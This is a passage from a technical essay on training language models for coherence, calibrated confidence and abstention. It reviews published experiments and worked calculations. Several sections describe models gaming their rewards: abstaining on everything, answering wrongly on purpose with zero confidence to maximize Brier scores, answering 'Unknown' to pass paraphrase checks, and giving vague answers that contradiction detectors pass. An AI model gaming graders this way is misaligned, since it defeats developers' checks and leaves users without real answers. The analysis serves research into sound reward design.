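This penalty may still be too small. The algorithm initially multiplies mutual predictability by 50, which gives the uniform labels in the example a lead of about 1,065 points. The formula counts each of the 50 contradictory pairs twice, but this subtracts only 100 points. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly. Whenever it finds a contradictory pair, it tries the consistent ways of labeling that pair and chooses the one with the highest score. Consistency then works more like a rule than a weighted penalty, which avoids having to decide how large the penalty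 should be.

Without the constraints, the labels on the comparison task almost always collapsed into a single value. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. That is fortunate, because the rule for factual questions doesn't forbid labeling every answer "False".

The results were much better than those of contrast-consistent search. The table gives accuracy for Llama models with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and 70 billion on the other two tasks.

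| Task | Internal Coherence Maximization | Training on given labels | Contrast-consistent search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Comparing chatbot responses | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the algorithm to label 5,000 comparisons for a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one assistant with these labels and another with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A separate grading model gave the two similar average scores. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

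They then designed a task to defeat the method. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions were only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing. It presumably found labels that predicted each other well but reflected some other idea of a good poem. Like the probes, the algorithm finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, so it succeeds when the developer's concept is one of them, as truth and mathematical correctness seem to have been for these models.

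### When coherence should favor the truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of this success. It uses "coherence" in a different sense, to mean the log probability that a pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers taken together. In its example, someone is asked which sauce they use on burgers and which they use on fries. Mayonnaise is not the most likely answer to either question, with a probability of 0.30 on burgers against 0.35 for mustard. But people who put mayonnaise on one always put it on the other, so "mayonnaise, mayonnaise" has a joint probability of 0.30, while "mustard, ketchup", which combines the most likely answer to each question, has a joint probability of 0.175. The most coherent set of answers can therefore differ from the set of individually most likely answers, even when a logical check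 would not favor either set.

The argument that all coherent answers score equally doesn't apply to this sense of coherence, because the pretrained model's training text supplies evidence that the reports themselves lack. Qiu and colleagues consider a developer who has correct answers to some of the questions and chooses the set of answers that best combines accuracy on those questions with high coherence. They prove a lower bound on the accuracy of the chosen answers and show that the bound is highest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the distribution that the true answers come from.

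The result requires some labeled questions and concerns rare, unlucky draws of those questions, not typical ones. Qiu and colleagues stress that a higher lower bound doesn't mean higher accuracy, and they did not compare the method with competing methods. The most important case here is the one in which the developer optimizes coherence alone. For that case, they only conjecture that a pretrained model contains enough information to replace the labels.

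The guarantee is also numerically weak. A simpler bound in the same paper states that with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of labeled questions, and G is log₂ e plus twice the bits needed to encode the full set of true answers using the pretrained model. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, 2,000 of them labeled, and the model gives each true answer a probability of 0.99 once it has seen the earlier ones. With δ = 0.01, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 45%. If the model gives each true answer 0.9, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The theorem gives a reason to use a good pretrained model, but it doesn't predict how well the method will work.

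Qiu and colleagues expect that optimization may settle on coherent but false answers if the true answers are less coherent under the pretrained model than a typical set of answers drawn from it. The sun poems are probably an example.

Their experiments show both improvement and collapse. A model with a billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 school math problems, using its own answers to some of them as examples for the rest. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but its best round averaged 45.9%, so on average accuracy had fallen from its peak by the end. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent but inaccurate. Drawing half of the new answers from the model's original behavior reduced the collapse.

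In another trial, described as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones under the same procedure. After many rounds, it answered the science questions in the style of the emotional ones, calling photosynthesis a "sacred invitation". The answers had become easier to predict from each other but less useful.

### Choosing the weight without outcomes

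A simple calculation shows why no single weight on the confidence term works. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 + d to a statement and 0.5 − d to its negation. It answers the two questions in separate sessions, and each answer includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of s. Training can lead the model to multiply each answer's distance from 0.5 by a factor k, which shrinks the distance if k is less than 1 and stretches it if k is greater than 1.

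The noise in the two answers doesn't cancel, so their sum misses 1 even when the model is honest. The average squared gap is 2(sk)², which the model can reduce by lowering k. Let the confidence term be the one from contrast-consistent search, with a weight of w. Ignoring the noise in that term, the expected loss is

2(sk)² + w(0.5 − kd)²

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best value:

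k = wd / (4s² + 2wd²)

With noise of s = 0.1, the best reports are as follows.

| Belief | Best report, w = 0.1 | Best report, w = 1/3 | Best report, w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

With no confidence term, the best report is always 0.5. With a weight of 1/3, the best reports for beliefs of 0.7 and 0.8 happen to match those beliefs, but a belief of 0.6 is best reported as 0.57 and a belief of 0.9 as 0.86. A weight of 1 makes the model exaggerate every belief in the table.

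Honesty is best (k = 1) when the weight is w = 4s² / (d(1 − 2d)). For s = 0.1, this is 0.33 for a belief of 0.8, 0.5 for a belief of 0.9, and 0.89 for a belief of 0.95, so a developer would need to know the belief to choose the weight that elicits it. The right weight also quadruples when the noise doubles, so a weight that suits questions on which the model's answers are steady will be too small for questions on which they vary a lot.

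The calculation overstates the benefit of the confidence term, because it assumes that the model can only scale its opinions up or down. A model that can give any answer does best by answering 1 to one statement and 0 to the other, which brings the loss to zero at any positive weight. How far training moves the model toward that solution depends on how long training lasts and how easy the solution is to find.

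The coherence penalty pushes answers toward 0.5 only because the answers are noisy. If s is zero, an honest model's answers already add up to 1, so it incurs no penalty and gains nothing by hedging. Developers could therefore reduce hedging by making the model's answers steadier, without penalizing uncertainty. But when s is zero, any confidence term, however small, rewards exaggeration.

### Adding outcomes for some questions

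Outcomes give the developer a better counterweight than a confidence term, since a proper score penalizes exaggeration as well as hedging. Suppose the loss is the squared negation gap plus the Brier score, and that the developer knows the outcomes of a share r of the statements, chosen so that the model can't tell which. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is

r[(1 − k)²d² + (sk)²] + 2(sk)²

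The term (1 − k)²d² is the cost of misreporting the belief, and r(sk)² is the extra Brier score that the noise causes. The best value is

k = rd² / (rd² + (r + 2)s²)

The table gives the best report for a belief of 0.8, first with noise of 0.1 and then with noise of about 0.03, the level that remains when a model averages ten sessions before each answer.

| Share of statements with outcomes | Best report | Best report, averaging ten sessions |
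| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.79 |

Even when every outcome is known, the best report is only 0.725. Some of this caution is justified, because noise worsens the Brier score and moving toward 0.5 reduces the noise. The best report would be 0.77 without the coherence penalty, which lowers it to 0.725.

Averaging ten sessions helps more than obtaining more outcomes. With outcomes for only a tenth of the statements, a model that averages comes closer to honesty than a noisy model with all the outcomes. Scoring the negations also helps, and it requires no new outcomes because a statement's outcome determines that of its negation. With outcomes for a tenth of the statements and no averaging, this raises the best report from 0.59 to 0.635.

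If the model can tell which statements have outcomes, it behaves as in the last row on those statements and answers 0.5 on the rest, as in the first row.

### A forecaster trained for accuracy, coherence and closeness

This calculation closely resembles how Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, although their loss also had a term for closeness to the original forecasts. Only the original question in each group of related questions had an outcome, and groups in the test set had about seven questions. But Yuan and colleagues averaged the Brier score over the original questions only, so the shortage of outcomes did not reduce the score's weight in the loss.

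GPT-5.1's forecasts were noisier than the calculation above assumed. The average squared gap on negation pairs was 0.047 for single forecasts and 0.011 for averages of ten. If the noise is independent between runs, these figures imply that each forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.14 and that noise accounts for about 85% of the squared gap for single forecasts. Averaging also improved the Brier score by 6.6%. But on sets of three or more exclusive outcomes, averaging reduced the squared gap by only 21%, so most of that incoherence was systematic.

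The results don't look like hedging, even though the calculation predicts a strong pull toward 0.5 with so much noise. The Brier score improved on the original questions and also on their negations, where it fell 20%, from 0.176 to 0.141, although training included no outcomes for the negations. If the model had become coherent by moving most of its forecasts close to 0.5, both scores would have moved toward 0.25.

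Yuan and colleagues also tested a statistical correction that pulls the forecasts in each group toward the group's average, more strongly when the forecasts are noisier. It reduced the squared gap on negation pairs by 15% and improved the Brier score by 0.9%, far less than training did. They don't report sharpness, so the trained model may have become slightly more or less cautious. They also don't report accuracy on the related questions other than negations, so more hedging could have gone unnoticed there.

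The result was probably good partly because the design removed much of the noise. For each forecast, the trained model received the whole group of related questions, with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each. Its probability came from the relative weight it put on the words "yes" and "no" rather than from a written number, which could vary from one run to the next. Its answers to a statement and its negation were therefore based on the same evidence, and it could make them consistent without moving either toward 0.5.

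A variant of the experiment supports this. The model read ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts for the same question instead of related questions, and the coherence term penalized differences between its ten revised forecasts. The Brier score improved by 8.9%, and the squared gap on negation pairs fell by 72%, although the model never saw a statement and its negation together.

The closeness term also discourages hedging. It penalizes the average squared change from the original forecasts, whether or not a question has an outcome. Suppose the originals were 0.9 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation. Hedging to 0.5 and 0.5 removes the coherence penalty but adds a closeness penalty of 0.10. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 also removes the coherence penalty and adds a closeness penalty of only 0.01. With equal weights on both terms, forecasts of 0.82 and 0.22 minimize the total penalty.

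In the calculation without outcomes, adding a closeness term with the same weight as the coherence term raises the best report for a belief of 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.75. For a belief of 0.6, the best report rises only to 0.55, so some hedging remains, especially on questions where the model's opinion is weak compared with the noise. Qiu and colleagues drew half of the answers from the original model, which is a similar safeguard.

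Unlike a confidence term, a closeness term doesn't reward exaggeration, because it penalizes moves away from 0.5 as much as moves toward it. Yuan and colleagues tested no variant without a closeness term, so its contribution to their results is unknown. The term also penalizes correcting any hedging in the original forecasts. If GPT-5.1 answered 0.5 when its evidence supported 0.8, only the Brier score on questions with known outcomes rewards a move to 0.8.

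## Abstention and how graders pay for it

The training objectives in the previous section required a probability for every question. If a model may also answer "I don't know", the grader must decide how to score that answer. A small change in that score can turn a model that always answers into one that often abstains.

### Abstention in consistency scores

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings, and counts how many pairs of answers match. The model's answers match on 85 pairs, and 12 of the 15 mismatches are on the 30 hardest questions. The table shows how abstaining on both wordings of some questions changes the model's score under three grading rules.

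| What the model does | Abstentions count as consistent | Abstentions don't count at all | Abstentions count as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers every pair | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Abstains on 30 random pairs | 89.5% | 85% | 59.5% |
| Abstains on the 30 hardest pairs | 97% | 96% | 67% |
| Abstains on every pair | 100% | no score | 0% |
| Answers "yes" to everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

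Counting abstentions as consistent makes sense if the developer only wants to know how often users will see a contradiction. An insurance assistant that says twice that it doesn't know whether a policy covers flooding has not contradicted itself. But of the three rules, this is the worst one to use in training, because abstaining always gets full marks and any answer risks losing them. The scoring function of Pres and colleagues, described earlier, has this problem.

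A score that leaves out abstentions measures how consistent the model is when it answers. Abstaining on the hardest pairs raises this score, while abstaining at random doesn't. Some of that gain is deserved, since it's useful for a model to recognize where it would be inconsistent. But 96% looks better than 85%, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell that the model skipped almost a third of the questions.

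The remedy is to report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, alongside the score. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for accuracy, in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and just under 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at the same coverage, and developers could do the same for consistency.

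Counting abstentions as failures suits tasks where every question needs an answer and the answer can express doubt. A forecaster that knows nothing can still report a probability of 0.5. If the only options are "yes" and "no", a model that doesn't know the answer has to guess, and the last row of the table shows that its guesses may contain no information. The rule eliminates abstention, but a model that knows nothing can still pass in other ways.

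A model may also answer one wording of a question and abstain on the other. A paraphrase check should probably count this as a failure because the model's willingness to answer depends on the wording, even though it hasn't contradicted itself. In other checks, answering one question and abstaining on the other can be reasonable. For example, someone may know that a candidate won by at least 1% without knowing whether the margin reached 5%.

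The developer could also give partial credit for abstaining. If matching answers to two wordings of a question earn 1 point, mismatched answers earn 0 and abstaining earns 0.8, the model gains by abstaining wherever its answers have less than an 80% chance of matching. But a model with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer to both wordings, so it gains nothing by abstaining. To make abstention depend on whether the model's answers are likely to be right, the developer needs some correct answers to grade against.

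### The break-even probability

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points from giving it. This is more than 0 if

p > L/(1 + L)

The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something.

| Penalty L | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
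| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 |

If abstaining earns a points instead of 0, the break-even probability becomes (a + L)/(1 + L).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the first row of the table to explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right, even a guess at a stranger's birthday, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers train models to do well under this grading and use it to compare them, so the models learn to guess.

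For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that guesses scores 76 on average, and the one that admits ignorance scores 70. If each wrong answer is penalized 3 points, the guesser loses 72 points for its 24 wrong answers and scores 4 on average, while the other model still scores 70.

Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how existing benchmarks score answers instead of adding separate tests for hallucination, because existing benchmarks dominate the leaderboards. The instructions should state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, so that answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above t. The model then doesn't have to guess how heavily errors are penalized, and an evaluator can check whether it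 abstains more often as t rises.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers was not enough to make the models of 2025 abstain when unsure. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and these rates barely changed with the penalty.

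### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. They trained six versions, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained on 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. This is roughly what the formula recommends. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles for part of training, but this fell to 10% by the end. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

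A second experiment used competition mathematics problems and a model with 4 billion parameters. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 points cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of problems, but the model abstained on 34% of them. Per 100 problems, it gave about 9 fewer wrong answers and about 26 fewer right ones. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3 points.

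Other researchers had more trouble with this kind of reward. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on factual questions, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell.

They trace this to the training algorithm. As in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, it compares a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Most of the groups that affected how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above average in such a group, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to find more right answers. If every response in a group is an abstention, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

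The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The last column is the average score per 100 questions under the three-way reward.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
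| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

Gao, Huang and colleagues instead propose a method called KARL, which rewards abstaining if none of the sampled responses to a question is right and penalizes it otherwise. In an initial phase, KARL also applies the right-or-wrong reward to part of the data so that the model first learns to answer. The resulting model scored better on the three-way reward than the model trained directly on it, so some of the latter's abstentions were a failure of training and not a sensible response to the penalty. The other model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, abstained on 83% of the questions under the three-way reward.

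### Why training can silence a model on questions it can answer

The formula describes what an ideal model would do on each question separately, but training adjusts one set of weights for all questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can produce the opposite result.

One of their simulations uses a penalty of 4.5, which makes the break-even probability 0.82. The model would be right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the others. It should answer the first half, where it would gain 0.45 points per question on average, and abstain on the second half, where it would lose 3.4. But at first the model can't distinguish the two halves well, so its willingness to answer rises or falls on both together. Because the losses are much larger than the gains, training lowers its willingness to answer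 on both.

The model may not start answering easy questions again, even once it can tell them from hard ones, because training can only change the balance between answering and abstaining if the model sometimes does each. The strength of the training signal is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 if the model answers half the time and about 0.01 if it answers 1% of the time.

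Che and colleagues prove that the standard penalty for moving away from the original model, which should pull the model back toward answering, fades along with the reward signal because both contain the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number to zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of factual questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 other questions, which it could answer reliably, fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering. The abstentions on easy questions therefore came from training on the hard ones.

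One run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, abstained for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions. So the collapse is not always permanent, but few developers would wait that long. The theory also applies only when answering every question loses points on average. That was common for difficult factual questions in 2025. On one benchmark with a penalty of 1, at least 33 of the frontier models tested scored below zero.

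### Small changes with large effects

If training followed the formula, a developer could choose how often a model abstains by adjusting the reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, giving 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a reward of −1 for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 should have affected only questions where the model had less than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, coverage dropped abruptly on all three sets of questions. Raising the reward further had little effect:

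| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Coverage, NaturalQuestions | Coverage, PopQA | Coverage, TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 52% | 19% | 74% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 47% | 23% | 73% |

On PopQA, the model answered slightly more often when abstaining paid better.

The jump probably comes from the common practice of dividing the scores in each group by their spread. In a group with four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention therefore gets the same reinforcement whether it scored 0.1 points more than the wrong answers or a full point more. So if abstaining scores even slightly higher than an error, the model learns to abstain on questions where it finds no right answers.

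Che and colleagues found that this division can also cancel the penalty. If a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, any penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, but training would reinforce answers this rare even if they were right only 70% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, left out the division and tested whether they could predict the penalty at which a model stops answering. Before training, their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got 70.1% of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems right. The break-even penalty for that accuracy is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model with penalties below and above this value.

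| Penalty, as a multiple of 2.34 | Accuracy needed | Share of problems the trained model abstained on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

At four times the break-even penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Below the break-even penalty, it still answered most of the problems on which its chance of success was too low to justify answering. Whether the model answered seems to have depended more on its average accuracy than on its chance of solving each problem, as one would expect if its willingness to answer rises and falls across all problems together.

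In the run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model kept answering because it improved. Its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering often enough to learn. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between getting better at the task and giving up on it. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only 77–80%, short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering. They suggest that the same race explains the temporary abstention on easy logic puzzles in the Reinforced Hesitation experiment.

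This suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves. A similar schedule helped when they tested it on a different task, in which the model could bluff instead of proving its answer.

### Moving the decision out of training

A developer can avoid the collapse by requiring an answer to every question during training and deciding afterwards which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to be accurate, then used a probe to estimate from each model's activations how likely its answer was to be right. Users see only the answers that score above a threshold, which the developer can change at any time. Across 27 comparisons at the same coverage, these models' error rate on answered questions was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of models trained to abstain with a three-way reward. They did better in 17 of the 27.

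The original model would have been wrong on 84% of the questions that the models trained to abstain declined to answer. A good confidence estimate applied to the original model picked out questions to decline about as well, at 85%. The models trained to abstain did better overall mainly because training had improved their answers.

A similar design works for coherence checks. If a model must always give both an answer and a confidence, it can't pass by abstaining. The developer then needs the model to report its confidence honestly, which again calls for proper scoring rules, but with a new complication.

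### Gaming a score for confidence

A proper score gives a forecaster who can't influence the event the best expected result for reporting their true probability. A model reporting confidence in its own answer can influence the event, because it chooses the answer. Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the model does its best, has a 60% chance of being right and reports 0.6, its expected reward is −0.24. If it instead writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0, it gets the maximum reward of 0, because its answer is certain to be wrong.

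If the grader marks "Unknown" wrong, it scores the same as a nonsense answer. A model that answers "Unknown" to every question passes every paraphrase check.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score alone or the logarithmic score alone, it answered at most 0.03% of questions correctly in every set they tried. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

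Adding a point for each right answer may be too small a reward to fix the problem. The table gives the expected reward for a model that answers as well as it can and reports its confidence honestly. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0 in every row, so that policy is better wherever the expected reward in the table is negative.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance |
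| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier only | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Logarithmic only | −0.61 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

With the full logarithmic score, a model gains by being wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 65%. With twice the Brier score, the threshold is 50%. The accuracy of the trained models roughly matches these thresholds. HotpotQA consists of questions about supplied passages, and in the modified version the researchers removed two passages at random.

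| Reward | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 66% | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 65% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 65% | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 65% | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Correctness + Brier | 65% | 63% | 20% | 51% |

On HotpotQA, where the model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, neither flawed reward did much harm. On the modified version, both did the most damage on the hard questions. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the task was difficult and miss the selective failure. On DeepMath, the model gave up on all the problems, even the easy ones, where its chance of being right was slightly above 50%. Its chances were lower on the harder problems, so giving up may have spread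 from those to the easy ones.

Tan and colleagues derive a simple test for whether a reward can favor wrong answers given with low confidence. If the reward uses a proper score for confidence, it passes when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence close to 0. The logarithmic score fails because a right answer given with almost no confidence gets an enormous penalty, which the extra point for being right can't offset. Reducing the score's weight to 0.19 shrinks that penalty enough to pass the test if the model has to state a confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

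### A reward for both accuracy and confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the reward in the last row of both tables. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, they give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This increases with p, so making an answer worse never helps. They prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its actual probability.

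The reward is closely related to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, which uses one quiz with a threshold t. If there are many quizzes with different thresholds, a model that reports a confidence c answers in those with thresholds below c and abstains in the others. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the results gives the model no incentive to be wrong, whatever weights the developer puts on the thresholds. With a weight of 2(1 − t) for each threshold, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c², which is the reward of Damani and colleagues. A single training run therefore covers every penalty for wrong answers, and the developer can choose one later.

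The guarantee is weak for very hard questions. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, its expected reward for trying is only 0.0025, compared with 0 for giving up. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1, so that improving an answer always earns a noticeable reward. With a weight of 2, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mixture that had made it stop answering. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model would learn to state it in words.

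A reward can also pass the test in theory and still lower accuracy in practice. One reward that Tan and colleagues tried satisfies all their conditions, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell from 53% to 33%. That reward gives little credit for answers that are unlikely to be right, so it may have given the model too little incentive to keep trying.

Rewarding confidence may not work better than rewarding abstention directly. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their Reinforced Hesitation models with a model trained in the style of Damani and colleagues, withholding that model's less confident answers. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did, especially when the penalty was large. However, it needed a separate model for each penalty. A single model trained with the penalty stated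 in each prompt abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match the separate models.

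## Vague free-form answers

A grader can recognize "I don't know" and decide how many points it earns. "It might rain" is harder to score because it looks like a forecast. If a model says in one session that it might rain on Tuesday and in another that it might not, both statements are true whether or not it rains. A negation check can test whether two probabilities add up to 1, but a grader comparing these two sentences can only look for a contradiction, and they don't contradict each other.

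### Four devices

The table shows four ways of answering vaguely, each with the model's answer to the opposite question.

| Device | Question and answer | Opposite question and answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility claim | Will it rain on Tuesday? "It might rain." | Will it stay dry on Tuesday? "It might stay dry." |
| Missing time or threshold | Will house prices fall in 2027? "Prices will come down." | Will house prices hold steady or rise in 2027? "Prices will hold up well." |
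| Coarse category | Will unemployment exceed 5% in December? "It will be in single digits." | Will unemployment be 5% or lower in December? "It will be in single digits." |
| Listing both sides | Will the bill pass? "Supporters cite its popularity, while critics cite the thin majority." | Will the bill fail? "Supporters cite its popularity, while critics cite the thin majority." |

Possibility claims pass the negation check. They also pass the paraphrase check, since "rain is possible" agrees with "it might rain". A conjunction check can catch them if the two events exclude each other. For example, a model asked separately about two candidates for the same seat can truthfully say that each might win, but it is wrong if it then says that both might win together. Like the fair-coin forecaster, a model that understands the question avoids this mistake without knowing anything about the candidates.

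The answers about house prices give no date or size. "Come down" could refer to 2029, and "hold up well" could describe a fall of 2%. A negation check catches the pair only if the grader assumes that both answers refer to 2027 and use the same threshold. The answers will usually pass paraphrase and conjunction checks, because "prices and rents will both come down" fits the separate answers about prices and rents. The vagueness also protects the model later, because nobody can mark "prices will come down" wrong at the end of 2027 when it may still come true. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that forecasting research is effectively limited to events defined well enough for someone to determine whether they occurred.

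The answer "single digits" passes all three checks, and it also hides noise in the model's estimates. A model that estimates unemployment at 4.9% in one session and 5.2% in the next would contradict itself about whether the rate is above 5%, but "single digits" is consistent with both estimates.

An answer that lists both sides also passes all three checks, because it takes no position that could conflict with another. It can be long, accurate and well sourced, so it's probably the hardest of the four to distinguish from a good answer. On questions of value, it may be the right answer.

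### How contradiction detectors label vague pairs

The automatic detectors that researchers use on free text mostly perform natural language inference, which means classifying how two texts are related. The label is "entailment" if the second text must be true whenever the first is, "contradiction" if the second must be false whenever the first is true, and "neutral" otherwise. "It might rain" and "it might not rain" are neutral, and so are the two answers about house prices, unless the detector supplies the missing date.

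If a coherence check counts only contradictions as failures, neutral pairs pass, so vague answers are the safest policy. A model whose answers contradict each other on 15 of 100 pairs can get a perfect score by adding "might" to the answers in those 15 pairs. It could also get a perfect score by answering every question with the same irrelevant statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France."

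Counting neutral pairs as failures catches the possibility claims, but it also penalizes good answers to two wordings of a question, which are often neutral too. If a model answers once that a bridge opened in 1932 and once that it is made of steel, both answers can be right and useful, but the model loses points for varying the details. Even under this rule, a model can pass by repeating the same coarse or two-sided answer, because every text entails itself.

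*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter kind of grader, which compares each sentence of an answer with a reference text. The answer fails if the text contradicts or fails to support even one sentence. But sentences that need no support, such as opinions, questions and disclaimers, get a fourth label and pass. An answer consisting entirely of disclaimers would therefore get full marks for accuracy.

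### What an answer rules out

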